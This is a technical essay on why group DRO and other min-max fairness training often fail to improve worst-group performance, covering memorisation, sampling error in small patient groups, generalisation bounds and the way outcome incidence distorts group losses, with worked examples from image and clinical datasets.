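Under standard training on CelebA, both methods fitted nearly every training photograph, but both correctly classified just 41.1% of the worst group's test photographs. Overall test accuracy was about 95% for each, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy or at training results would have missed this failure.

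ERM and group DRO give different results when the network can no longer fit every training example. ERM then fits the smallest group poorly, because those examples barely affect the average loss. Group DRO cannot neglect that group, and with a smaller generalisation gap its training result carries over to new images. Early stopping prevents memorisation, but with ERM it lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 41.1% to 25.0%. Group DRO with early stopping reduced average accuracy by one to three percentage points.

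In several rows with early stopping, test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, probably because the training figure covers all of a single pass through the data, including the start, when the network had barely learned the task. The right kind of regularization also depends on the network. Stronger L2 penalties, for example, did not help BERT.

### Can different weights lead to the same network?

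Under standard training on Waterbirds, group DRO and ERM both reached 100% training accuracy, yet group DRO's test accuracy on the worst group was 17 points higher, far more than the sampling error of about two points. Many different networks fit the same training images perfectly, and the group weights can influence which of them training reaches because they act early, while the losses are still large.

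In other settings, the weights provably make no difference in the end. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study all methods that train on a weighted average of the losses, including those that keep changing the weights, such as group DRO. Their simplest case is a linear model with a squared-error loss and more parameters than training examples.

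An invented example shows why the weights drop out. Two patients have the measurements (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and the recorded outcomes 1 and 0. The model multiplies each measurement by a parameter and adds up the results. Every training step changes the parameters by some multiple of the first patient's measurements plus some multiple of the second's. If all parameters start at zero, they must therefore end at a × (1, 0, 1) + b × (0, 1, 1) for some numbers a and b. Fitting both outcomes exactly requires

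2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0

The only solution is a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. Giving the second patient nine times the weight of the first changes the path and speed of training, but training still ends at the same parameters, so the model makes the same predictions for every new patient.

With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin between ill and healthy training patients, again whatever the weights. For very wide networks with squared-error loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of reweighted and standard training become the same as the width grows. If a penalty is weak enough that the training loss still falls below a small value ε, the two sets of predictions can differ only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to √ε. Only a penalty strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data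 gives the weights a lasting effect, which matches the results on birds and faces.

The proofs assume very long training and either a linear model or an extremely wide network. ResNet-50 is neither, so group DRO's lead on Waterbirds does not contradict them. It does show that group DRO can succeed even when training loss approaches zero, although failure is likely.

### Allowing for group size

Strong penalties reduced the generalisation gaps in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments but left them unequal. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by only 1.0 point for the largest. They therefore added a term to each group's loss that stands in for its expected gap:

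minimise over θ: max over g { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant that the developers tune. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group therefore counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is about 0.23 below the large group's.

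The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the penalty had already made the gaps more alike, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. At C = 4, the adjustment overcompensated on Waterbirds, and the larger groups did worse.

The adjustment cannot replace the penalty. In the invented example with C = 1.5, the term is about 0.05 for group A and 0.15 for group B. The largest adjusted loss is then 0.43 for T and 0.37 for U, so U now correctly ranks above T. But the largest adjusted loss for S, the memorised version, is only 0.16, so S still ranks first.

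The square root comes from general theory about how fast estimates improve with more data. In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee for group DRO with the same dependence on the smallest group. But the real gap also depends on how varied a group's patients are and how hard they are to diagnose, which the formula leaves out. Pfohl and colleagues tried correcting for group size on hospital records, but this did not improve predictions of death.

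### Memorised exceptions

Memorisation does more harm to a group whose members are exceptions to an easy rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows this with simulated data. Each example has a reliable feature that the model learns slowly, a misleading cue that it learns quickly, and random details unique to that example. The cue agrees with the right answer in 90% of training examples.

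Without the unique details, the model first relies on the cue and gets the remaining 10% wrong. Training then corrects these errors by making it learn the reliable feature. When the details are present, the model uses them to fit the exceptions. The training loss reaches zero, so no error is left to make the model learn the reliable feature, and it follows the cue on new data. Bayat and colleagues give a medical parallel in which networks meant to detect COVID-19 on X-rays relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

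Memorisation can also be harmless. In another simulation by the same team, the unique details were fainter, and the model learned the true pattern and used the details only to fit random errors in the training answers. Its predictions for new examples stayed accurate. The damage in the first simulation came from memorisation combined with a misleading cue.

Measurements on Waterbirds show how much of a group's disadvantage the generalisation gap can explain. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports these accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM.

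| Group | Training | Test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 1.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% | 12.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% | 12.7 |

Accuracy on the exceptions falls by about 12 points between training and test, and accuracy on the typical images by about 1 point or less. But this network had not memorised the exceptions. At test, it was 61 points less accurate on landbirds on water than on landbirds on land, and 50 of those points were already present in training. Min-max training would have had a large training gap to reduce here, unlike in the networks that reached 100% training accuracy.

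Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) tested more directly in *FairDropout* whether memorisation causes the errors. In a network trained on CelebA, they searched for the smallest set of internal units whose removal changes the network's answer for one photograph while preserving its answers for others. These sets were smaller for photographs of blond men than for other photographs, which suggests that a few units had memorised individual photographs of blond men. Removing one such set improved worst-group test accuracy in about three-quarters of cases.

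They then built this into a training method that sets some units aside for memorising, gives each training example a fixed random selection of those units, and switches all the memorising units off at test time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% with ERM to 77.8% with this method on Waterbirds, and from 69.1% to 75.6% on CelebA. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, it rose only from 68.6% to 70.6%.

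### Do larger networks treat the worst group worse?

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger networks trained with ERM did not do worse for the worst group, which is evidence against the capacity to memorise being the main problem. They varied the depth and width of several families of image and language networks and trained each until it fitted nearly all of its training data. Among networks first trained on other, general data, larger ones made fewer errors on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Size made no clear difference on CelebA or for networks that started from random parameters.

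This evidence weakens the claim that network size itself causes the problem, but not most of the memorisation account. All of the networks fitted their training data, so the study compares memorising networks only with one another. A larger network that has already been trained on a wide variety of images may also start with better features, which would offset its greater capacity. The result also applies to ERM, whereas Pham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger networks did worse for the worst group when training gave minority groups extra weight, which is closer to min-max training.

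LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) later found, in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, that larger pretrained networks generally help the worst group, but only with a suitable way of balancing the classes, meaning the possible answers. When they drew the rarer class more often or gave it a higher weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on a set of online comments collapsed as training continued and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting, because the network sees the smallest group's few examples again and again. Stopping training early, at a well-chosen point, appeared to reduce the collapse.

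### From misleading cues to patient groups

Medical studies usually define groups by sex, race or age, which seldom predict a diagnosis as strongly as a water background predicts a waterbird. A network then has no easy rule that works for most patients but fails for one sex or race, so memorisation need not hurt one group more than another. The MIMIC-CXR images that Nanfack and Belilovsky used fit this pattern. They defined groups by race, sex and whether the X-ray showed any finding, and the smallest group had 7,846 training images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds. Limiting memorisation gave only a small gain on the MIMIC-CXR images, as one would expect.

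The consolidation results of Cherepanova and colleagues also show this. The baseline's AUC fell by 0.315 for men and 0.309 for women between training and validation. The network had memorised the images of both sexes to almost the same extent.

Clinical studies found little benefit from min-max training even when they took steps against overfitting, such as the small network used by Zong and colleagues or the dropout and stopping rule used by Pfohl and colleagues. In the hospital records, group DRO even made predictions worse for younger patients. Vanishing training losses are unlikely to explain this, because reweighting the groups has little effect when their losses are all near zero. Memorisation therefore cannot be the whole reason why min-max training has helped so little in medicine.

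Memorisation may still be part of the reason, because ordinary precautions often fail to prevent it. BERT used dropout in the MultiNLI experiments and still reached 99.9% accuracy on its worst training group. In the experiments where group DRO helped most, the regularisation was strong enough to visibly lower training accuracy. Comparing each group's training loss with its loss on new patients is therefore a better way to judge whether a clinical network has memorised its patients than checking which precautions its developers took.

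Memorisation should matter most for patients who are exceptions to a clinical shortcut. Pham and colleagues mention networks that detected a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain used to treat it, and so performed poorly on patients not yet treated. Groups defined by both the diagnosis and the presence of a drain would resemble those in the bird and face experiments.

Developers may not need to identify the cue exactly. In a further experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues defined the training groups by lipstick instead of sex, along with four irrelevant traits such as glasses, which made 64 groups. With a strong penalty, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups. It reached 86.7% when it had the correct groups, and ERM reached 37.8%.

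## How much do small patient groups contribute to the gap?

A small group makes memorisation easier and also causes two kinds of sampling error. The model learns from an unrepresentative sample of the group, and a test on only a few patients gives an unreliable measure of its performance for that group. Both errors affect min-max training, because it acts on the highest group loss and researchers judge it by the lowest group score.

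### The worst-off group is partly the unluckiest

A group's mean loss in the training data is an estimate of its mean loss among all such patients. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in this estimate, is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of the number of patients in the group. By chance, some groups contain more hard cases than usual and others fewer. Min-max training focuses on the group with the highest observed loss, which tends to be a group whose loss is overestimated.

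Suppose eight groups of 50 patients all have a true mean loss of 0.40, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.60. Each observed group loss then has a standard error of 0.085. On average, the highest of the eight is about 0.52 and the lowest about 0.28. If the losses stayed there for ten updates of group DRO with a step size of 1, the group with the highest loss would have eleven times the weight of the group with the lowest, although the model has the same true mean loss for all eight. Training would then fit the particular patients in the highest-loss group more closely and the other patients less closely.

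Chance errors in single batches matter less than chance errors in the make-up of the training set. Batch errors largely average out because each batch contains different patients, but the training set stays the same throughout training.

Chance can also hide a group that the model serves badly. If a small group's training sample happens to include few hard cases, its training loss is low and min-max training gives it too little weight. The size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues adds the same amount to the loss of every group of a given size, so it cannot correct for an unusually easy sample in one group.

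### A bound for one group and for the worst of several

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance error. It requires each patient's loss to lie between 0 and 1, as when a wrong answer counts 1 and a right answer 0. It also requires that the developers fixed the model before looking at these patients. For a group of n patients,

probability that |observed loss − true loss| > t is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²)

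Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin t of 0.19 for 50 patients, 0.14 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

Estimating the loss of the worst of G groups requires the estimates for all G groups to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one is off by more than t is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the factor 2 becomes 2G and n becomes the size of the smallest group. If every group's observed loss is within the margin of its true loss, the largest observed loss is also within the margin of the largest true loss. The margin is 0.24 with eight groups of 50 and only 0.29 with a hundred groups of 50. It grows much more when the same patients are split into smaller groups, from 0.07 for one group of 400 to 0.24 for eight groups of 50.

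*FAST-CAD* (Sha, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives this bound for a system that detects strokes from video and speech, trained with both group DRO and an attribute adversary. The data are 2,430 simulated people rendered with a game engine, in 12 groups defined by age, sex and posture. The reported AUC is 92.5% overall and 90.8% in the worst group, women over 60 who are lying down. This group is also the smallest, with 74 people, 37 of them with a stroke. By a standard formula, an AUC from so few people has a standard error of about 3.6 points, about twice the 1.7-point gap between this group and the overall AUC.

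Their own bound is looser still, allowing the observed gap in error rates to differ from the true gap by up to 0.41 for groups of this size. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual difference is usually much smaller. But the standard error alone is large enough that the true worst group could easily be different from the observed one.

### When the model has learned from the same patients

Hoeffding's inequality does not cover the training loss of a trained model, because training has adjusted the model to those very patients. Laakom and colleagues study what this does to fairness. They define the fairness generalisation error as

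average gap on fresh data − average gap on the training data

Both averages run over many random training sets. For demographic parity, the gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions. Any finite sample has some gap by chance. Laakom and colleagues measure the gap on fresh samples as large as the training set, so the chance gap cancels out for a model that has learned nothing from its data.

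One study trained four networks on the COMPAS criminal records to predict reoffending, with sex as the protected attribute. One used ERM, and the others each added a different penalty on unequal predictions. All four had a larger gap on unseen people than on the training set, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties slightly reduced this difference, called the fairness generalisation error, while others increased it, in some cases to twice that of ERM. A model with a larger error can still have a smaller test gap than ERM if the penalty lowers the training gap enough, but its training gap is a worse guide to its test gap.

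The simplest form of their bound for demographic parity is, roughly,

fairness generalisation error ≤ √( (n/2) × (1/(n₀+2) + 1/(n₁+2))² × I )

Here n is the number of people in the training set, and n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. The added 2s prevent division by zero. I is the mutual information between the model and its training data, a measure of how much the model reveals about the people in that data. It is zero for a model that does not depend on its data and large for one that memorises it. For the same I, the bound is three times as large with groups of 1,000 and 100 patients as with two groups of 550.

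For equalised odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and diagnosis. If group B has 100 patients and 20 of them are ill, those 20 determine the bound, however many patients group A has. In this example, the bound is about eight times that for demographic parity with the same I.

The mutual information of a large network is hard to compute, so Laakom and colleagues also derive tighter bounds that use the model's losses instead of its parameters. These bounds followed the measured errors closely on COMPAS and on census data. All their bounds apply to gaps between two groups in demographic parity or equalised odds. None covers the largest group loss, as the guarantee of Sohoni and colleagues for group DRO does, so they do not show how much of a gain from min-max training will carry over to test data.

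Laakom and colleagues also tested balanced sampling by sex. With 2,500 training examples, it cut the test gap from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty method, from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, and only from 0.136 to 0.126 for the third. They present this as support for their theory, but balancing adds no new people to the smaller group. The benefit was also smaller with 250 examples, where overfitting is worst. At that size, the first method's gap fell only from 0.056 to 0.042. More likely, balancing helps because a penalty computed on a batch is less noisy when both groups are well represented.

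### Newer bounds

A bound that separates the two groups shows which one causes the uncertainty. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, start from an earlier result of this kind and extend it to several measures of fairness:

true gap ≤ observed gap + √( (K + ln(4√n_A/δ)) / (2n_A) ) + √( (K + ln(4√n_B/δ)) / (2n_B) )

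K measures how far training has moved the model from a starting point fixed before anyone saw the data, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 patients in group A, 100 in group B, K = 5 and δ = 5%, group A adds 0.08 to the margin and group B adds 0.24. Recruiting 9,000 more patients for group A would lower the total margin from 0.32 to 0.27, while recruiting only 900 more for group B would lower it to 0.16.

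Bastian and colleagues' own version is tighter. It computes an upper and a lower limit for each group's error and takes the widest gap that those limits allow. Developers can train a model by minimising a mix of the limit on the error and the limit on the gap, so that training penalises uncertainty about a small group. Bastian and colleagues tried this on data about income, reoffending, credit and medical spending, with models that take a weighted vote among simple one-threshold rules. The limits were close to the test results in most cases, except for a non-random model on the medical survey, which had the most variables. A chest X-ray network is far more complex than any of these models, and the theory so far handles only two groups.

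The formula above applies to a classifier that picks a model at random for each patient, and Bastian and colleagues show that the gap for such a classifier can be misleading. Suppose one model is always wrong for group A and never for group B, and another is the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gives both groups a 50% error rate, so the gap is zero even though each model is as unfair as possible. The same caution applies to the randomised min-max models of Diana and colleagues.

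Developers also check their models against the same data many times. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, treat each comparison of settings, choice of a saved version and decision to stop as a step that passes some information about the data into the final model. The bound on the generalisation gap grows with the square root of the total information passed, so twenty equally informative steps give a bound about 4.5 times as large as one step does. Choosing the version with the best worst-group validation score also raises the bound, and the increase is largest when the worst group is small.

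Zamani and colleagues also distinguish between removing information about patients' groups from a model, which is the aim of an attribute adversary, and making sure that a gap measured on the training data also holds in the population. The second requires a limit on how much the model depends on the patients' groups and their other data combined. An adversary can therefore succeed completely while the measured gap remains unreliable. These results are upper limits, so a large value does not prove that a model has overfitted.

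*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) makes the stronger claim that finite data alone must produce unequal results, even when the data contain no errors and a perfectly fair and accurate model exists, but its theorem does not rule out equal error rates. The theorem concerns the error rate outside a group divided by the error rate inside it, where the divisor may not fall below a chosen floor. For any learning method, there is some error-free population in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4, and equal error rates satisfy this bound because they give a ratio of 1. The intuition behind the claim is still reasonable, since a model can do well overall while failing a group that is rare in a finite sample.

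Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. That conclusion rests on a lower bound on overall error that holds in the same setting at every floor. At the highest floor, more data does not lower the bound, because the setting allows any pattern of diagnoses and no method can learn them all. The difficulty comes from allowing any pattern, not from requiring fairness.

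### How many ill patients it takes to measure sensitivity

If a model has true sensitivity s in a group and the test set contains n ill patients from that group, the observed sensitivity has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). With s = 0.80, the standard error is 0.09 for 20 ill patients and 0.03 for 200. Two standard errors either side of 0.80 give a range of 0.62 to 0.98 for 20 patients and 0.74 to 0.86 for 200.

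A group's sensitivity is estimated only from its ill patients. If 5% of a group of 400 test patients are ill, the estimate is based on 20 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 290 ill patients in each group.

Retraining with new random seeds does not reduce the sampling error in a small group's test score, because every run is tested on the same patients. The score can therefore vary little across seeds and still be very uncertain.

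### Why the observed gap is too large on average

Chance errors in a single group's sensitivity cancel out over many test sets, but they make the best-minus-worst gap too large on average, because the gap is always taken between the highest and lowest observed sensitivities and can never be negative. The table gives the average observed gap when every group has a true sensitivity of 0.80, so the true gap is zero. The figures use the normal approximation.

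| Ill test patients per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With five groups of 20 ill patients each, a perfectly fair model would show an average gap of 21 percentage points by chance. This overestimate shrinks when the true gap is much larger than the chance errors, because the same groups then come out best and worst almost every time.

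The observed worst-group score has a matching downward bias, because the truly worst group's observed score is right on average and the lowest observed score can never be above it. Two methods tested on the same patients have similar biases, so comparing their gaps is safer than taking either gap at face value, but the difference between the gaps can still be mostly noise.

### A diabetes model whose fairness changed with the data split

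*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these effects can be. The study used an attribute adversary rather than min-max training, but the measurement problem is the same. The data cover 768 women of Pima heritage, 81 of them over 50. The study compared logistic regression with a small neural network that had an adversary trained to predict the patient's age group.

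The main test set had 154 patients, including only 13 over 50, nine of whom had diabetes. Detecting one more or one fewer of those nine changes the group's recall by 11 percentage points. Yata and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on five other random splits of the data.

| Age group | Diabetic patients in main test set | Found by logistic regression | Found with adversary | Mean recall over five splits, logistic regression | Mean recall over five splits, adversary |
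|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 (63%) | 9 (56%) | 45% | 44% |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 (66%) | 19 (66%) | 57% | 60% |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 7 (78%) | 74% | 73% |

In the main test set, the model trained with the adversary correctly identified two more diabetic patients over 50 than logistic regression did, which raised recall in that group by 22 points, but one fewer under 30. The recall gap between the best and worst groups rose from 0.10 to 0.22. If the model's true recall were 63% in every group, a test set with these numbers of diabetic patients would show an average gap of about 0.21 by chance. The gap with the adversary is therefore about what one would expect from a model with equal true recall in every group, and the smaller gap under logistic regression may have been luck.

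The main test set was also misleading about which group the model served worst. Under logistic regression, patients over 50 had the lowest recall on that set but the highest average recall across the five other splits. Developers who relied on the main test set would have tried to improve results for the group that the model usually served best.

Across the five splits, the mean gap fell from 0.33 to 0.30, with a standard deviation above 0.27 for both models. The adversary narrowed the gap in three splits, widened it in one and left it unchanged in one. Yata and colleagues conclude that they cannot distinguish this improvement from sampling variation.

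They also acknowledge that they chose the adversary's strength by the model's recall on the main test patients, which makes the reported results too favourable. In the tuning results, the network's recall on those patients was 0.648 with the adversary switched off, the same as the final model's recall with it on. The final model found one more diabetic patient than logistic regression did, but this may be due to the network and not the adversary.

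### Where group size is not the main cause

Small groups cannot explain every case in which fairness failed to carry over from training to test data. In the CheXpert experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues, the network trained on X-rays of roughly 20,000 women, which gives a Hoeffding margin of about 0.01. A shortage of women in the training data therefore cannot explain much of that result, although a test set of only 234 images could produce a sizeable gap by chance.

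Sampling error is also a minor concern in the prostate cancer study, which had about 55,000 Black patients.

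## Why can a lower worst-group loss fail to mean better diagnosis?

Lowering a group's training loss may not improve diagnosis, even when the group is large and that loss is a good guide to its loss on new patients. Min-max training minimises cross-entropy, but clinicians judge a classifier by how well it ranks patients, how many ill patients it misses at the threshold they use, and whether its stated risks are right. A group's cross-entropy reflects all of these, but it also depends on how common the outcome is in the group and how much patients' records reveal about it. An adversary that compares raw losses can therefore put extra weight on a group that the model already serves as well as it can.

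### Common outcomes raise the loss

The Stanford hospital records show the effect of incidence, meaning the share of patients who have the outcome. Take a model that ignores the record and gives every patient the death rate p of their age group. Since a fraction p of the patients die, the group's mean loss is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This quantity is the entropy of the outcome. For ages 18 to 30, p is 0.69%, so the entropy is 0.0343 + 0.0069 = 0.0412. For ages 75 to 90, p is 4.08%, so it is 0.1305 + 0.0400 = 0.1705. The table lists these losses next to the AUC that Pfohl and colleagues measured for their trained ERM model.

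| Age | Patients | Died in hospital | Loss from predicting the death rate alone | AUC of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 24,638 | 0.69% | 0.041 | 0.73 |
| 30–45 | 47,177 | 0.61% | 0.037 | 0.89 |
| 45–55 | 28,847 | 1.79% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 55–65 | 37,717 | 2.51% | 0.117 | 0.82 |
| 65–75 | 38,555 | 2.91% | 0.132 | 0.79 |
| 75–90 | 35,206 | 4.08% | 0.170 | 0.73 |

A model that predicts only each age group's death rate cannot rank patients within a group, so its AUC is 0.5 in every group, but its loss is four times as high in the oldest group as in the youngest. The trained model ranked patients equally well in these two groups, but its losses still followed the death rates with few exceptions. Pfohl and colleagues found that the order of the groups by loss was essentially unrelated to their order by AUC or calibration error. Records available at admission contain fairly little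 information about who will die. Predicting each age group's death rate gives a mean loss of about 0.098 over the whole cohort, compared with the trained model's loss of 0.090 on its test patients.

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher loss, whether or not the higher loss reflects worse diagnosis. With a step size of 1 and losses of 0.170 for the oldest group and 0.041 for the youngest, each update raises the oldest group's weight relative to the youngest's by 14%. After ten such updates, the ratio of their weights is 3.6. With a step size of 0.01, the same shift takes about 1,000 updates, but training could run for up to 15,000 batches.

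The losses could become equal only if the model predicted deaths among the oldest patients almost perfectly or did much worse on everyone else. The min-max objective would permit the second outcome. If the model predicted a 14% risk of death for every patient aged 18 to 30, twenty times the true rate, that group's loss would rise to 0.163, still below the oldest group's 0.170.

Differences in incidence can also make loss comparisons misleading when the groups are racial. In the two intensive-care databases, Pfohl and colleagues report a lower death rate for Black patients (9.2% and 9.6%) than for white patients or those in the remaining category. Comparing raw losses would tend to give Black patients the least weight, however badly the model ranked them. At Stanford, the "Other" category had the highest death rate, 2.9%, and tied for the highest AUC.

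### Some outcomes are harder to predict

Two groups can have the same incidence and still differ in how predictable the outcome is. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, a group's cross-entropy has two parts:

group loss = lowest loss that the record allows + cost of predicting risks that differ from the group's true risks

Training can change only the second part. The first is noise that no classifier can remove without better measurements.

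Suppose groups A and B are the same size, half the patients in each are ill, and half of each group have a certain finding on their X-ray. In group A, 90% of patients with the finding are ill, as are 10% of those without it. In group B, the figures are 60% and 40%. The lowest possible losses are 0.325 for A and 0.673 for B. The table shows the results for a model whose only input is the finding.

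| Training | Risk with finding | Risk without | Loss in A | Loss in B | AUC in A | AUC in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75% | 25% | 0.398 | 0.727 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Min-max | 60% | 40% | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Min-max on excess loss | 76% | 24% | 0.389 | 0.737 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Min-max training lowers the worst group's loss by 0.054 but doesn't change how the model ranks patients. At a threshold of 50%, the model flags the same people as before and still misses 40% of the ill patients in group B. The stated risks become correct for group B but less accurate for group A, whose patients with the finding now receive a stated risk of 60% when 90% of them are ill. Group A's loss rises by 0.154.

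If the record also includes the patient's group, ERM can bring the loss to 0.325 for group A and 0.673 for group B, and extra weight on B does not lower its loss further. B's loss is still twice A's, so the adversary keeps shifting weight to B. After ten updates with a step size of 1, B has 32 times the weight of A. A's patients then hardly affect the model's parameters, even if the model has not finished learning about them, while it may go on fitting chance patterns in group B. Stopping training when the worst group's loss levels off adds to the problem, because B's loss levels off at its floor regardless of how much A's could still fall.

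The example also suggests that min-max training and ERM have the same solution when the group with the highest loss under ERM is already at its floor, because no classifier can then lower the maximum loss. In the ideal case, this happens when the same findings imply the same risk in all groups or when the record identifies the group. The solutions are also the same if ERM gives every group the same loss.

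The Stanford models received each patient's age, sex and race as inputs, so in principle ERM could already fit each group's own risks, leaving little for reweighting to correct. This probably explains the lack of benefit there better than memorisation does, though real models have limited data and fit those risks imperfectly. Pfohl and colleagues similarly conclude that, to do better for a particular group, developers may need more patients from it or new measurements that make its outcome less noisy.

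### Adjusting for incidence and steering by AUC

Pfohl and colleagues tried two repairs to the way group DRO sets its weights.

The incidence-adjusted version subtracts the entropy of the outcome from each group's loss before updating the weights. A model that predicts only each age group's death rate then has an adjusted loss of zero in every group, so the adversary does not upweight the oldest group. If the model learns something from the record, its adjusted loss falls below zero, and weight moves towards the group where it has learned least. The adjustment does not correct for noise. In the example above, the outcome has an entropy of 0.693 in both groups, so the adjusted losses are −0.368 for A and −0.020 for B. The difference between them is the same as before the adjustment, so B gains weight just as fast.

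The AUC-steered version replaces the loss with 1 − AUC. For the ERM model, this value is 0.27 for both the youngest and the oldest patients and 0.11 for those aged 30 to 45. The youngest group's training weight would therefore rise, whereas under the raw loss it would fall.

Neither the incidence-adjusted nor the AUC-steered version of group DRO beat ERM. When the groups were age bands, every version of group DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. The incidence-adjusted version worsened them the least and the AUC-steered version the most.

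Most of this pattern is expected if incidence misdirects the weights. The failure of AUC steering is harder to explain this way, because steering by AUC should have helped the youngest patients. A likely reason is that this group has so few deaths, about 170 in the whole cohort and 106 in the training set. A batch of 512 patients divided equally among the six age groups contains 85 of the youngest and, on average, 0.6 deaths among them. More than half of such batches contain no deaths in this group, so its AUC is undefined. In a batch with one death, the AUC depends on where the model ranks that single patient. Weights based on such estimates mostly reflect chance, and any extra weight the group does receive makes the network fit its 106 training deaths more closely.

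### Measuring each group against its own best

A more complete fix subtracts the lowest loss that each group could reach, which leaves the excess loss. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used this method for language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, because training on the raw loss focused almost entirely on topics that are hard to predict, such as long news stories. They estimated each topic's lowest loss with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. An error that is the same for every topic does no harm, because only differences between topics affect the weights. Pfohl and colleagues' incidence adjustment is a similar but cruder method.

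Agarwal and Zhang (2022) analyse the general case in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. In their example, one group always has the value 0.1, and the other has 0 or 1 with equal probability. A developer must choose between predicting 0.3 and 0.6 for everyone, and the loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, noisy group | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
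|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Min-max training picks 0.6, which spares the noisy group 0.03 and costs the other group 0.21. Training on the largest excess loss picks 0.3.

Minimizing the largest excess loss can also select a poor model, as Agarwal and Zhang show with a second example. Suppose three models have losses in two groups of 0 and 1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.51 and 0.4. The lowest loss is 0 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the models' largest excess losses are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, and the excess criterion selects the second model. Ordinary min-max training selects the third, which has less than half the second model's loss in the second group and only 0.01 more in the first.

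The floor also has to be estimated, which is difficult for small groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) applies excess loss to patients who have had different sets of tests. Patients with fewer tests generally have a higher floor, so comparing raw losses makes them look neglected. To estimate each group's floor, the method trains separate models on some of the group's patients and evaluates those models on the rest. It then lowers the estimate by a margin for uncertainty, so that a group does not get too little weight in training because its floor was set too high.

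For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin lowered the estimated floor from 0.237 to 0.027, which makes the hospital look much further from its best achievable loss than it probably is. In a test with four cardiology hospitals that shared no measurements, the method had a worst-group excess loss of 0.219, worse than every method it was compared with (0.178 to 0.201). It did better on a US health survey when the researchers gave each group different measurements, chosen to make the floors differ. Its worst-group accuracy was then 64.5%, compared with 62.8% for REMIND, which applies group DRO to raw losses. With the survey's original groups, whose floors were similar, ordinary group DRO on the measurements common to all groups did slightly better than the method.

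Their results on mammograms show most directly how far loss and diagnosis can diverge. The task was to sort breast density into four categories.

| Method | Worst-group loss | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights by group size | 3.685 | 64.5% |
| REMIND | 3.042 | 64.2% |
| Separate model for each group | 1.287 | 41.4% |
| Konti and colleagues | 1.052 | 62.2% |

Giving all four categories a probability of 25% would produce a loss of 1.386. The first two methods have much higher losses because they sometimes assign high probability to the wrong category, yet they have the highest worst-group accuracy. Konti and colleagues' method cuts the worst-group loss by 71% compared with weighting by group size, but its accuracy is 2.3 points lower. More reliable probabilities are useful, but the lower loss does not mean that the model read more mammograms correctly. The method also changes the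 network's design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of excess loss.

### One threshold, unequal errors

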